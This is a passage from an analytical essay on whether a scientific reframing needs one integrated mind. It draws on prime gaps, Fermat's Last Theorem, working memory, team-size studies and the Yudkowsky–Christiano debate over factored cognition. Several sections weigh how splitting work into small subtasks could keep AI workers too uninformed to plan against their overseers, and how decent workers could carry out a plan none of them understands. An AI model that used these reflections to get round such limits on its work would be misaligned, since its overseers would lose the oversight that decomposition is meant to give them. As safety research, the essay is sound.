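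The biggest improvement after Zhang's came from outside the shared project. Maynard had recently been a graduate student and was used to trying out ideas alone. He was deliberately avoiding anything too close to the project when he returned to ideas he'd had about the sieve months earlier and saw how to get past what had blocked them. Roughly, earlier sieve weights depended on the product of the shifted numbers, whereas Maynard's depended on the divisors of each number separately. Green (2014), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, calls the resulting proof much simpler. It gave a bound of 600 without the new distribution estimates, which were the hardest part of both Zhang's work and the project's.

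The participants had little reason to question the sieve while their bound was falling every day, and when it stopped falling they turned to writing up their results. Tao had nevertheless begun to reach similar conclusions independently, so running the project's incremental work did not stop him from rethinking the sieve.

### Making a frame and working within one

These cases suggest that one or a few people make a frame, while many can share the work within it. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026), a specialist's history of the prime-gap problem, largely supports this distinction. Lewulis sorts the advances by which part of the method they improved. He describes Maynard's idea as a change to the framework, and Polymath's large numerical effort as work on the optimisation problem that the framework produces.

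But he classes Zhang's proof as a stronger input to the existing framework, which Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had developed. Tao and his colleagues describe Zhang as reviving and brilliantly modifying older arguments, then combining them with that method. If they and Lewulis are right, the most celebrated advance on the problem did not change its basic framework, which is a serious difficulty for premise 2, that breakthroughs come from reframing. Calling Zhang's modifications a reframing too would save the premise only by making it true by definition.

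The Polymath group also made a small reframing of its own, which blurs the distinction further. Maynard had shown that the gap is at most 12 if a certain unproved conjecture holds. To do better, the group needed to raise a measure of the sieve's efficiency above 2, and for weeks they made slow progress, reaching 1.845, 1.937 and then 1.951. Then they found that they could allow a slightly wider class of functions if they accepted a penalty elsewhere. The efficiency rose to 2.018 and the bound fell to 8, and later to 6, though they had to assume a stronger conjecture. This looks like the constraint relaxation that solves matchstick equations, except that the group had already proved that Maynard's sieve could not give a bound below 12 without modification. People stuck on a matchstick equation have no such proof, so they must guess whether to keep searching or relax a constraint.

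The record of 246 stood for twelve years. Stadlmann (2026) lowered it to 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes* by combining the strengths of Zhang's and Maynard's approaches, which Polymath had found hard to do for pairs of primes. She did this without AI, according to the mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026). Within days, AI companies announced bounds of 212 and then 186. Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher behind the 186 bound, told Han Yangmei (2026) in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* that the new proof makes fuller use of the existing sieve and is not a major mathematical breakthrough.

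### Who reframed Fermat's Last Theorem?

The history of Fermat's Last Theorem is a harder test, because it contains an obvious reframing that no one person made. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians spent most of the next three centuries proving this for individual exponents or batches of them. By 1993 they had proved it for every exponent up to four million, but infinitely many remained.

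In the 1980s Gerhard Frey drew attention to a different question. Suppose that there is a solution for some prime *p* greater than 3. Then anyone can write down the curve

*y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*^*p*)(*x* + *b*^*p*).

The right-hand side is zero at three values of *x*, and the distances between them are *a*^*p*, *b*^*p* and *c*^*p*, all perfect *p*th powers. Frey argued that a curve this peculiar should not exist.

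His reason was a conjecture that grew out of work by Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura in the 1950s. For each prime *q*, one can count the solutions of such a curve in the system of *q* numbers and note how far the count is from *q* + 1, as in the example with 5. The conjecture implies that the same list of differences also comes from a modular form, a function on the half-plane with symmetries of the kind Poincaré studied. Frey thought his curve would violate this, but he couldn't prove it. Serre identified precisely what was missing, and Kenneth Ribet proved it in 1986. Ribet showed that if Frey's curve came from a modular form, there would also have to be one of a type that mathematicians already knew did not exist.

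Fermat's Last Theorem would now follow from the part of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture that covered Frey's curves. Andrew Wiles worked on that part for seven years, mostly alone and in secret, and announced a proof in June 1993. Reviewers found a gap, which Wiles closed in September 1994 with his former student Richard Taylor, after realising he could use the failed method to fix an approach he had abandoned years earlier.

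Other people had turned Fermat's equation into a question about curves before Wiles, the obvious example for the one-mind view, began the work that required deep new ideas of his own. Taniyama and Shimura had proposed a conjecture about these curves without trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Frey connected the conjecture to the theorem but did not prove the connection. Ribet proved it but could not prove the conjecture. Each passed on a result that could be stated on a page and used without repeating the work behind it. So a reframing does not have to happen in one mind, and premise 3 is false if it means that it must.

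The premise holds if it means only that people who can't see the whole problem could not have done this work. Frey, Serre and Ribet had all spent years on curves and modular forms, and they knew what their results were for. Ribet's step was the most like a subtask. Serre had stated exactly what needed proving, so a specialist could conceivably have proved it without hearing of Fermat, though very few people could have proved it at all. Frey's step is much harder to imagine as an assignment, because a manager who knew enough to ask him what Fermat's equation had to do with modular forms would already have made most of the discovery.

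## What it means to hold a whole problem in one mind

Several people took part in turning Fermat's equation into a question about modular forms, and none of them began with the whole route in mind. Whether that counts against premise 3, that nobody can assemble a reframing from subtasks, depends on what an integrated mind is. Bringing everything relevant to bear on a problem, and being able to revise any part of it, could mean at least four things. They are easiest to tell apart with a detective on a murder case:

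- Attention: everything relevant is in attention at once. The detective thinks of every clue at the same moment.
- Memory: everything relevant is in one memory that a single process can call on. She has one case file and can look up any clue when she needs it.
- Revision: one continuing line of thought can change any part of the work. She can go back and drop her own assumption about the time of death.
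- Judgement: one judge decides what counts as a solution. Other people may find all the clues, but she decides when the case is solved.

### How much fits in attention

Nobody can attend to all of a large problem at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can briefly hold about seven items in mind, such as seven unrelated digits. Nelson Cowan later reviewed a wide range of experiments in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) and put the limit at about four chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person treats as one unit. In *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (2015), he gives the example of the letters FBICIAUSA, which are three chunks to anyone who recognises FBI, CIA and USA.

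Miller agreed with the lower number. He told Cowan in 2000 that people probably reach seven by silently rehearsing the start of a list and combining it with a fading echo of the end. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that when an experiment prevented this rehearsal, people recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned to treat as one.

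Psychologists still dispute the exact limit of working memory. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites a study in which people could hold four or five colours in mind but only one or two shaded cubes. Some psychologists think working memory has a fixed number of slots, and others think it is a limited resource that people can divide among many items, with less for each. But every estimate is far smaller than the number of facts that mattered in the electrodynamics of moving bodies.

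Experts can hold a whole problem in mind because chunks can contain other chunks. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) gives the example of paragraphs made of phrases, which are made of words, letters and finally pen strokes. Someone who holds four chunks, each made of four smaller chunks that each contain four items, can easily reach 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 items. A physicist can think of "Lorentz's theory" as one item, while a student has to keep track of the separate equations.

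Expertise lets a person think about more of a problem, but it can also hide the assumption that needs to change. A thinker can retrieve the contents of a chunk but doesn't attend to them until they unpack it, and then something else has to leave their attention. The students who couldn't see X as two matchsticks knew it too well as a numeral. Einstein's mistaken belief about weak gravitational fields may have lasted so long for a similar reason, if it had become part of what he meant by agreeing with Newton.

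Scientists use notebooks to hold much of what they can't keep in their heads. Einstein and Besso needed dozens of manuscript pages for the Mercury calculation alone. If an integrated mind had to keep a whole problem in attention at once, Einstein's mind would not have qualified, and premise 3 would be false.

### Five hard cases

The other three conditions are harder to apply, because real thinkers often meet one without meeting the rest.

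| Case | One memory? | One line of thought that can revise anything? | One judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientist who works from notes and forgets in between | Yes, if notes count | Yes | Yes |
| Two close collaborators | No, but they talk constantly | Yes, shared between them | Two, who have to agree |
| A ship's navigation team | Partly, on the chart | Not in routine work | On some ships |
| An AI model that works from its own summaries | Only what it wrote down | Yes, within that limit | Yes |
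| Sixty copies of a model that share files | Only the files each copy reads | Only in the copy that coordinates them | The coordinating copy |

A scientist who returns to a problem after several years may remember little of her own argument. She reads her notes, works out what she meant and carries on. If she then solves the problem, most people would still say that one mind solved it. But a colleague could have read the same notes, and if they were enough for her to resume the work, they may have been enough for the colleague too. She has some advantages, such as her training and any hunches she never wrote down, but how much those matter probably varies a lot from problem to problem.

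The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky worked together unusually closely. *Kahneman, Tversky, and Kahneman-Tversky* (Johnson-Laird, 2024) describes how they spent their afternoons talking, finished each other's sentences and wrote every sentence of their papers together. On a good afternoon they wrote only a handful of sentences. Kahneman later called the result "a joint mind that was better than our separate minds" (quoted in Quality Digest).

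Kahneman and Tversky's best-known theory began with a reframing. Kahneman was reading a textbook that Tversky had helped to write, and was puzzled that it graphed the value of money against a person's total wealth but described gambles as gains and losses. He thought that in daily life people care about changes, so the two men made value depend on gains and losses relative to a person's starting point. Tversky suggested turning gambles about gains into gambles about losses. People tend to prefer a sure $900 to a 90% chance of $1,000, but they would rather take a 90% chance of losing $1,000 than accept a sure loss of $900. The theory explains both choices, unlike the standard theory of the time.

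Johnson-Laird thinks it helped that Kahneman knew less about the subject than Tversky, because he didn't take the usual description for granted. So a reframing can come out of an exchange between two people. But this gives little support for splitting a problem into subtasks, because both men worked on the whole problem together. The partnership faded mainly because they moved to different cities and could no longer meet regularly, which suggests that they had needed long conversations and not just each other's results. Johnson-Laird knew both men well and wrote his article as a tribute, and Tversky seems to have left no account of his own.

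The navigation teams that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied on US Navy ships divided their work much more sharply. In open water, one person usually navigates alone. Near a harbour, the calculations can be too much for one person, so a team takes over. Observers look at landmarks through telescopic sights and report the direction of each as three digits. A plotter draws each direction as a line on the chart, and the ship is where the lines cross. Two lines would fix the position, but the team uses three because they form a small triangle that grows if any line is wrong.

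This job is a good example of a subtask because an observer can do it without thinking about where the ship is. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, found that the teams made surprisingly many mistakes but caught nearly all of them. Team members could see and hear one another's work. Navigators also start with the simplest jobs and move up, so the plotter had once been an observer and knew the mistakes observers make. Some ships add an evaluator, who checks the quality of the work without doing the calculations.

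One ship's navigation team had to change how it fixed the ship's position when an engineering breakdown disabled an important navigational instrument as the ship was entering harbour. After a rather chaotic search, the team settled into a new way of dividing up the calculation. Hutchins (1991) argues in *Organizing Work by Adaptation* that the organisation discovered this solution before any of its members did. Each person had adjusted to what seemed to be the demands of their own job, and together these adjustments produced a sensible system.

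This counts against the idea that a new arrangement must exist in one person's head first, but it was a much smaller conceptual change than relativity. The team changed who did which part of the arithmetic, but everyone still described the problem in terms of bearings and lines on a chart, and everyone knew what would count as an answer. They could also hear each other throughout, unlike the strangers in Ought's proposal for factored cognition.

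An AI language model has a context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time. When a project outgrows the window, the model can write a summary and continue from that. It is then much like the scientist with her notes, except that it has no faint memories of the work to fall back on. A mistake in the summary can easily carry into everything that follows. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* notes two places where the model coordinating a mathematical research run later summarised its own session incorrectly.

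That model launched about sixty copies of itself, and each saw only a written brief and the files it was told to read. Their shared training made the copies similar, but it didn't make them one mind, any more than identical twins in separate rooms are one person. Developers can connect copies more closely. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes teams of AI agents that coordinate while they work, which is more like the navigation team.

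### A mind is made of parts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a reason to think that access to one large memory matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, he started from how scientists test theories. Anything a scientist knows might bear on anything else, so in principle "our botany constrains our astronomy". Support for a hypothesis also depends on how simple and plausible it makes the scientist's beliefs as a whole. Fodor concluded that a part of the mind that can use only its own information could not decide what we believe.

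The same reasoning applies to a person who sees only a subtask, since the right answer may depend on something outside it. But Fodor's argument requires only that a thinker be able to consult any fact, and nobody consults them all. The philosopher Peter Carruthers distinguishes a system that can use no outside information from one that can use some of it at a time. A worker who may ask for any document is the second kind of system, but still won't ask for a document if nobody suspects that it is relevant.

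Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, has described how ordinary thought gets around this. He pictures a person's understanding as countless specialised parts that are idle most of the time and become active when a relevant situation comes up. A programmer can get by with the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac, despite its exceptions, because seeing a file path will remind her of one.

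Byrnes compares this to a meeting. You sit quietly until someone suggests an idea you tried last week, and you immediately say it didn't work. In factored cognition, you present your report and leave the room. When the idea comes up an hour later, you aren't there to object, and the others don't know they should have asked you. This makes Byrnes cautiously pessimistic about factored cognition, though he allows that it might work.

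An organiser could try to fix the problem by sending every new idea to everyone who has already reported. With 1,000 reports and 1,000 new ideas, that means a million questions, which would be impractical for a human committee but may be feasible with AI. However, each recipient would also need the notes from its earlier work to recognise a problem, and would learn more about the whole project from every idea it received. That would weaken the safety case for small subtasks, which relied partly on workers knowing too little to plan anything.

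Marvin Minsky, another of the founders of AI, also thought of a mind as a collection of parts, which he called agencies. In *The Recursion Principle*, he considers someone comparing two ways to arrange the furniture in an imaginary room. If the person's machinery for spatial thinking split in half to work on both arrangements, and each half had to split again for smaller jobs, soon "each job would end up with no mind at all". People avoid this by working on one part of a problem at a time with their full ability. To do that, they have to remember where they left off on the other parts so they can return to them later.

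AI developers can avoid the first difficulty by copying the entire model, so that each subtask gets the model's full ability. But copying doesn't provide a way to track unfinished work, compare results or change the plan in response to them, and Minsky thought a mind needs machinery for all of this.

If Byrnes and Minsky are right, even a lone genius is a collection of parts, so the number of parts can't determine whether a thinker can reframe a problem. That must depend on how the parts are connected: what memory they share, whether one can interrupt another, and whether a late discovery can change an early decision. More connection isn't always better, since more communication did not always help the computer-simulated groups that Hutchins (1995) describes in *Cognition in the Wild*. One possible reason is that people who constantly hear each other may all settle on the same mistake.

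### The meaning the argument needs

Premise 3 is easiest to accept if "integrated" means only that there is one judge, since someone has to decide whether a proposed theory solves the problem. But a laboratory could meet that requirement with a human judge and still divide all the other work. This reading also gives little support to premise 4, that such a mind must pursue goals, because a judge who only accepts or rejects finished answers doesn't have to plan how to find them.

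A single shared memory is also a mild requirement. A library is a shared memory that has no goals, and a thousand workers could consult it in turn. If this were all Premise 3 required, it would rule out workers who are cut off from the library, as in the strictest forms of factored cognition, but still allow plenty of division of labour.

The later premises take holding a whole problem in one mind to mean being able to revise it: one continuing line of thought can use what it has learned to change any part of the work, including the question. Einstein did this when he gave up general covariance and returned to it two years later. A worker with a fixed question can't do this, however good their answer is. Premise 4 also builds on this meaning, because a thinker that keeps changing its plan has to keep track of what the plan is for.

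But even this doesn't require a single brain, since Kahneman and Tversky did it together, or an unbroken memory, since a scientist can work from notes. A series of short-lived workers might also be able to do it, if each read the previous worker's notes and was free to change anything. If they could, premise 3 might be true and yet undermine the plan for safe research much less, because people could read everything that passed from one worker to the next. Anyone who thinks they couldn't has to explain what a discoverer carries forward that the notes would leave out.

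## Whether individuals or teams make the breakthroughs

If a reframing needs one line of thought that can revise anything, knowledge should be more useful in one person's head than spread across several people. Researchers have looked for this effect in comic books, patents and tens of millions of scientific papers. They could not observe reframing itself, so they measured substitutes such as prices and citations.

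### The same knowledge in one head or several

The closest test is *Superman or the Fantastic Four?* (2006), in which the management researchers Alva Taylor and Henrich Greve compared individual comic book creators with teams. They counted the genres each creator had worked in, such as crime, fantasy and horror, and judged success by the comics' market value. Because values can fall as well as rise, the data include flops.

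Teams produced more of both the very valuable and the nearly worthless comics, but individuals were better at combining diverse knowledge. Epstein writes in *Lateral thinking* that a person who had worked in two genres did worse than a team of three who had worked in one genre each, but a person who had worked in more than four did better than a team with the same genres between them. The number of genres a creator had worked in mattered more than the publisher's resources, the creator's years of experience or the number of comics they had already made.

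Someone who believes premise 3 would expect this, since the individual gets more out of the same knowledge than the team does. However, publishers may offer a fifth genre only to people who are unusually good, so the number of genres may partly measure talent. Taylor told Kardashian (2011), in *different roads to innovation*, that a team that has had time to learn to work together comes close to a single great innovator, though it is "never quite as good". A comic can also be valuable without anyone having reconceived anything.

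Among patents, however, teams do better on average. Singh and Fleming (2010), in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, argue that collaboration makes failures rarer and breakthroughs more common. One explanation is that colleagues talk each other out of bad ideas and bring more ideas to combine.

In *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021) asked whether the advantage of working in a team depends on how easily an invention splits into parts. They studied American patents from 1985 to 2009 (more than a million, according to Goizueta Business School's *Innovation*) and counted a patent as a breakthrough if it was in the top 5% of its class for citations. Teams did better than lone inventors with utility patents, which cover how a thing works, but no better with design patents, which cover how it looks. The shape of a bottle,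 for example, is hard to divide between two designers because the curve has to work as a whole.

Design and engineering differ in many other ways, so Chan and colleagues also compared utility patents with one another. Lone inventors did relatively better on inventions that were hard to split, which the researchers traced to the difficulty of coordinating a team. Lone inventors who had previously collaborated could even outperform teams on such inventions. This is some of the best evidence for a moderate version of premise 3, that splitting a problem gets harder as its parts become more entangled. It doesn't suggest that splitting ever becomes impossible. The result about past collaboration also suggests that a person can absorb what colleagues know and then use it alone.

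### The disruption index

The best-known claim about science itself comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which became a paper in *Nature* in 2019. They analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and pieces of software using the disruption index, which is based on the idea that when a paper changes how people think, later authors cite it and stop citing what came before.

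To calculate the index for a paper, sort the later papers into three groups. Some cite the paper but none of its references (*F*), some cite the paper along with at least one of its references (*B*), and some cite its references but not the paper (*R*). The index is

*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*).

Suppose that ten later papers cite a paper on magnets. Seven of them cite none of its references, and three cite at least one. Another ten papers cite only the references. Then *D* = (7 − 3)/20 = 0.2. Scores range from 1, when all the later papers cite the paper but none of its references, to −1, when they all cite both. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. The 2001 paper on the human genome, which has a very long list of authors, scores −0.017.

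Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Small teams also built on older and less popular work. To check whether large teams were simply doing different kinds of research, Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists' work in smaller and larger teams and controlled for subject matter, and nearly two thirds of the effect remained.

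Wu and colleagues also found that larger teams produced more papers that joined distant fields, but only up to eight or ten members. Beyond that size the effect reversed, and the largest teams produced fewer such papers than solo authors. Wu and colleagues infer that an unusual combination is more likely to be published if it falls within a few people's experience than if it has to be pieced together from many people's.

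Small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. This counts against explaining small teams' disruptiveness by how their members think. If small teams disrupt because each member can grasp the whole problem, a grant shouldn't change that. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may favour safe proposals, or that a team with a funded plan feels bound to follow it.

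### Whether the effect is real

Critics have since argued that the index mostly measures how many references a paper has. Suppose the magnet paper had one more reference, to a popular laboratory manual. One of the seven papers that cite it but none of its original references also cites the manual, as do 180 papers on other subjects. Now *F* is 6, *B* is 4 and *R* is 190, so *D* falls from 0.2 to 2/200, or 0.01, even though the discovery is the same.

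Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, point out that larger teams cite more references. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, the trend reversed. They also warn that if a database is missing a paper's reference list, it can't count later papers as citing those references, so the paper's disruption score is falsely high.

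Huang and Xie then proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. On this index, disruption rises with team size, from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index also ranks a random Nobel Prize-winning paper above a random ordinary one 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the original index.

Within weeks, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new index almost always rates a major paper as disruptive. Take a paper with 100 citations and one of its references with 40. Even if every paper that cites the reference also cites the newer paper, the score is (60 − 40)/100, still positive. Most of a famous paper's references have far fewer citations than it does, so the average score is positive almost regardless of what the paper did.

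Their example is a Nobel Prize-winning experiment from 1995. Physicists cooled sodium atoms until they formed a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state in which the atoms behave like a single wave. Another group had already done this with rubidium. The sodium paper scores −0.55 on the original index, which seems fair for an experiment that extended another group's work, but +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

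This is a strong objection to the new index, but it doesn't show that the original claim is right. Lin and colleagues compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that papers by teams were still more likely than solo papers to be among the 5% that built most heavily on earlier work. That supports the half of the claim that says large teams develop existing work, but the other half, that small teams disrupt, matters more for breakthroughs. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, report that the overall link between team size and disruption remains when they account for references, citations and date. Huang and Xie cite other researchers who accounted for references and citations and found that the link largely disappeared.

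The two sides also disagree about how long to wait before counting citations. Lin, Li and Wu say a five-year wait can make large teams look more disruptive, because small teams' work often takes a decade or more to be recognised. Huang and Xie tried waits of two to 30 years on older papers, and the original index favoured small teams for every wait.

Even a perfect index of this kind would not measure reframing. A convenient method for purifying a protein can replace every earlier method in the citations without changing how biologists describe their problems. Author counts are also a poor guide to who contributed. Watson and Crick count as a team of two, although they relied on X-ray work by Rosalind Franklin, who was not an author of their paper. Einstein would count as a team of one in 1905, and Besso's contribution would not be recorded.

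### Working at a distance

If people need to share a great deal to reframe a problem, they should do it less often when communication is harder. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications. As the distance between collaborators grew from zero to more than 600 kilometres, the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from 28% to 22%. Most of this gap came from differences between the people and projects, because when the researchers controlled for field, period, team size and individual authors, the share fell only from 20.4% to 19.5%.

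That penalty is small, and it was measured with the disputed index. The second half of the study doesn't depend on the index. It uses statements of who did what, which some journals ask authors to provide, from 89,575 papers. When the same scientist moved from a local team to a remote one, the chance that they helped conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while the chance that they performed experiments hardly changed. Remote teams were also less likely to have a junior and a very senior scientist conceive a project together.

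Distance may make it harder for people to think up a project together. Or a team may already have its idea and then look for a distant laboratory with the right equipment, in which case the distance results from how they divided the work. The second explanation fits the history of general relativity, where Einstein could share out calculations once he had chosen the framework. We can't tell from the contribution statements which explanation is right, and authors may be generous or political about who conceived what.

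### Around the laboratory table

For *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar followed leading molecular biology laboratories and recorded their weekly meetings to study reasoning as it happened, instead of relying on what scientists remembered years later.

Experiments often gave unexpected results, and the scientists spent much of their meetings trying to explain them. Baker (1994), in *Use of Unexpected Findings*, analysed four meetings of a prominent immunology laboratory and found that the group reasoned at length about such results. Dunbar concluded that answering questions is "a potent mechanism of inducing conceptual change in scientists" (quoted in xcorr's blog post *how real science labs work*, 2014). Less experienced scientists were more inclined to hold on to a hypothesis, and a colleague's question could force them to think about their results differently.

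Dunbar also described two laboratories that, at about the same time, both had trouble with a protein sticking to a filter. In one, people from varied backgrounds discussed it at a meeting, drew analogies with problems they had seen elsewhere, and had a solution within minutes. The other, made up of specialists in a single bacterium, spent weeks testing possible fixes. This is only one comparison, and fixing a filter problem is far from a conceptual breakthrough like relativity, but both groups had the same problem and differed in what their members knew.

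The science writer Steven Johnson made these observations famous. In a passage reproduced in Writing for Your Life's *At the conference table*, he writes that most of the important ideas emerged at meetings of a dozen or so people, and that solitary moments of discovery were rare. This probably overstates the case, because a tape recorder on a conference table misses ideas that occurred to the speaker alone before the meeting. The behaviour of the mathematicians at the blackboard changed minutes before they exclaimed, which suggests that an idea may form before anyone says it aloud.

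In Dunbar's meetings, different people can do two jobs that premise 3 treats as one. A colleague who knows little about a project can see that an explanation doesn't work, or ask a question that makes the presenter reconsider it. The presenter, who knows the project in detail, can then work out what else would have to change. But even the colleague has just heard the whole presentation, and can ask another question if the answer is unsatisfying.

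### Discoveries made more than once

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent discoveries like these are the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 discoveries that two or more people made independently, and he suspected that many other discoveries seemed to have only one discoverer because a rival heard the news and stopped working on the problem.

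Merton thought genius was real, and that a great scientist is someone who makes many discoveries that would otherwise have needed many other people. His example was Lord Kelvin. A total of 30 other scientists also made at least 32 of Kelvin's discoveries, and without him they would still have made them between them.

If two people who don't know each other reframe a problem in the same way, much of the explanation must be something they shared, such as the published state of their field, which makes the individual mind less special. To illustrate how often a discovery would have happened anyway, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price in 1963 compared researchers to 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach into a tree with 1,000 apples and grasp one at random. The expected number of apples with exactly *k* hands on them is close to 1,000/(*e* × *k*!).

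| Hands on the apple, or discoverers | Apples expected | Merton and Barber's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Cannot be counted |
| 1 | 368 | Not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |

The match is surprisingly good, though Price's model is less accurate for the rare cases with more discoverers. In his orchard, hundreds of apples have two or more hands on them, but more than a third have none. So there can be a long list of multiple discoveries even if many other discoveries were ready to be made and nobody made them.

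The main limitation for premise 3 is that Darwin and Wallace each had the whole problem in mind. That both reached the same idea shows that neither was indispensable, but not that a hundred people, each with a fragment of the problem, could have reached it. Multiple discovery indirectly supports the case for dividing the work. If several people in a field are ready to take the last step, many smaller contributions must have brought the field to that point, and some of those might be suitable subtasks.

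### Whether researchers stack

Nate Soares thinks extra people stop helping at the last step, at least in AI alignment. In an online essay, he argues that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in about a quarter of the time. He observes that anyone with the skill and vision to make real progress sets off in a new direction. Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, do not speed each other up, and adding Wentworth does not speed up either of them. Assistants and like-minded colleagues might make one such researcher about twice as fast. Soares says he has tried several ways of getting leading researchers to work in the same direction, and failed.

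His explanation is that the space of possible approaches is enormous and people need an intuition to guide them through it. Few people have a promising one, and no two are likely to have the same one. In his deliberately crude model, every vision would succeed after 30 years of work, so a field with ten visionaries still takes 30 years.

Soares admits that real paths differ in length, and this matters more than he allows. Suppose that each path takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely and independent of the others. One researcher needs 30 years on average. If *n* researchers take separate paths and never help each other, the expected wait for the first success is 10 + 40/(*n* + 1) years. That is 20 years for three researchers and 14 for nine, which is less than half the wait for one. The gain would be much smaller if the paths shared the same obstacles, or if most of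 them led nowhere.

The observation is also somewhat circular. Soares contrasts people who push in a promising new direction with those who do incremental work, so anyone who joins an existing programme and speeds it up is less likely to count as a visionary. And people's efforts may fail to combine only while a field is young. The Polymath project could divide the work on prime gaps only after Zhang had supplied a method to improve.

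Soares's explanation is about humans, whose intuitions differ because they have lived different lives. Sixty copies of one AI model start with the same intuitions, so they may have much less trouble agreeing on a direction, but the danger is that they all agree on a bad one.

### What each member can see

All these studies count people, but premise 3 is about how much of the problem each person can see. So even if Wu and colleagues are right that small teams disrupt more, their finding doesn't support premise 3. And even if Huang and Xie are right, it doesn't follow that a large organisation of AI workers could make breakthroughs.

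In a team of three, everyone has usually read the same papers, heard the same arguments and seen the draft. Any of them can say that the whole approach is mistaken. If the standard for an integrated mind is being able to revise any part of the work, each of them may meet it. Their success is compatible with premise 3, and so is the success of a team of 50 in which four people did the thinking and the rest ran the instruments.

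Workers in factored cognition each see only a fragment of the problem. Hardly any scientific team has worked this way, so databases of papers and patents contain almost no examples of it, successful or otherwise. A test of the premise would have to keep the number of workers the same and vary how much of the problem each one sees.

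## Whether subtasks can add up to a reframing

Taken literally, premise 3, that nobody can assemble a reframing from subtasks, is false. People can split any computation into steps so small that a clerk can do each one by looking up a symbol in a table, writing down another and passing the paper on. If Einstein's brain obeyed physical laws that a computer could simulate, enough clerks with enough paper could in principle have worked through everything it did from 1907 to 1915. Their papers would have contained general relativity, though no clerk would have known it. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano disputes this.

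People who say that a reframing can't be decomposed must therefore mean that it can't be split among workers who each understand their own part. These workers wouldn't need to understand the whole. An observer on a Navy ship knows what a bearing is and can notice that his telescope is pointing at the wrong lighthouse, while the clerk with the table can't notice such a mistake. This matters for safety, because people who understand their work have some chance of seeing when it goes wrong. In the debate over Christiano's proposal, workers who only follow the table are called "human transistors".

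### One-day workers and a method from calculus

Christiano once described to Yudkowsky how a very large group of small workers might operate, with each person working for a single day, passing around the others' phone numbers, and nobody knowing the overall picture. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Yudkowsky thinks that the room as a whole can understand Chinese, but that the man can't use the room's understanding to order the food he likes. In the same way, decent people could carry out a plan that none of them would approve of, because none of them understands it.

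As a challenge, Yudkowsky then asked how a clever worker, copied many times, could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each copy arrives knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of the day, and then disappears.

This is a way of training a neural network, which means adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors. The simplest method measures how steeply the error slopes with respect to each weight and takes a small step downhill. A better step also allows for how fast the slopes themselves are changing. The table of these rates of change, the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights needs a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation never writes the table out. It only needs the result of multiplying the table by a list of numbers *v*, which is approximately

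(slopes at *w* + ε*v* − slopes at *w*) / ε,

where *w* is the list of current weights and ε is a small number. Measuring the slopes twice replaces a trillion entries.

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation, which he admitted was slightly out of date, because he wanted a method with no simple metaphor. People can get a feel for a second derivative by thinking about a car speeding up. He knew of no comparison that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design, and he thought such a person would be very unlikely to invent one. The workers could succeed by running a program much smarter than themselves, but then each would be like "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine", and their good intentions would have no effect on what the program did.

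With hindsight, a manager could split much of this into fair subtasks for workers who know only algebra. One worker could check whether the method ever uses the table except to multiply it by a list. Another, given a slope of 6 at one point and 6.6 at a point 0.1 further on, could work out that the slope is changing at a rate of 6. But a manager who thought of these questions would already have had most of the idea, and Yudkowsky's challenge was to invent it.

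### Christiano's replies

Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He argued that an AI system acquires bad aims because something in its construction optimises for them. He hoped to start with weak agents that contained no such optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. The plan works only if a group can become more capable without harmful optimisation, which he thought depended on how far people can break cognitive work into smaller tasks.

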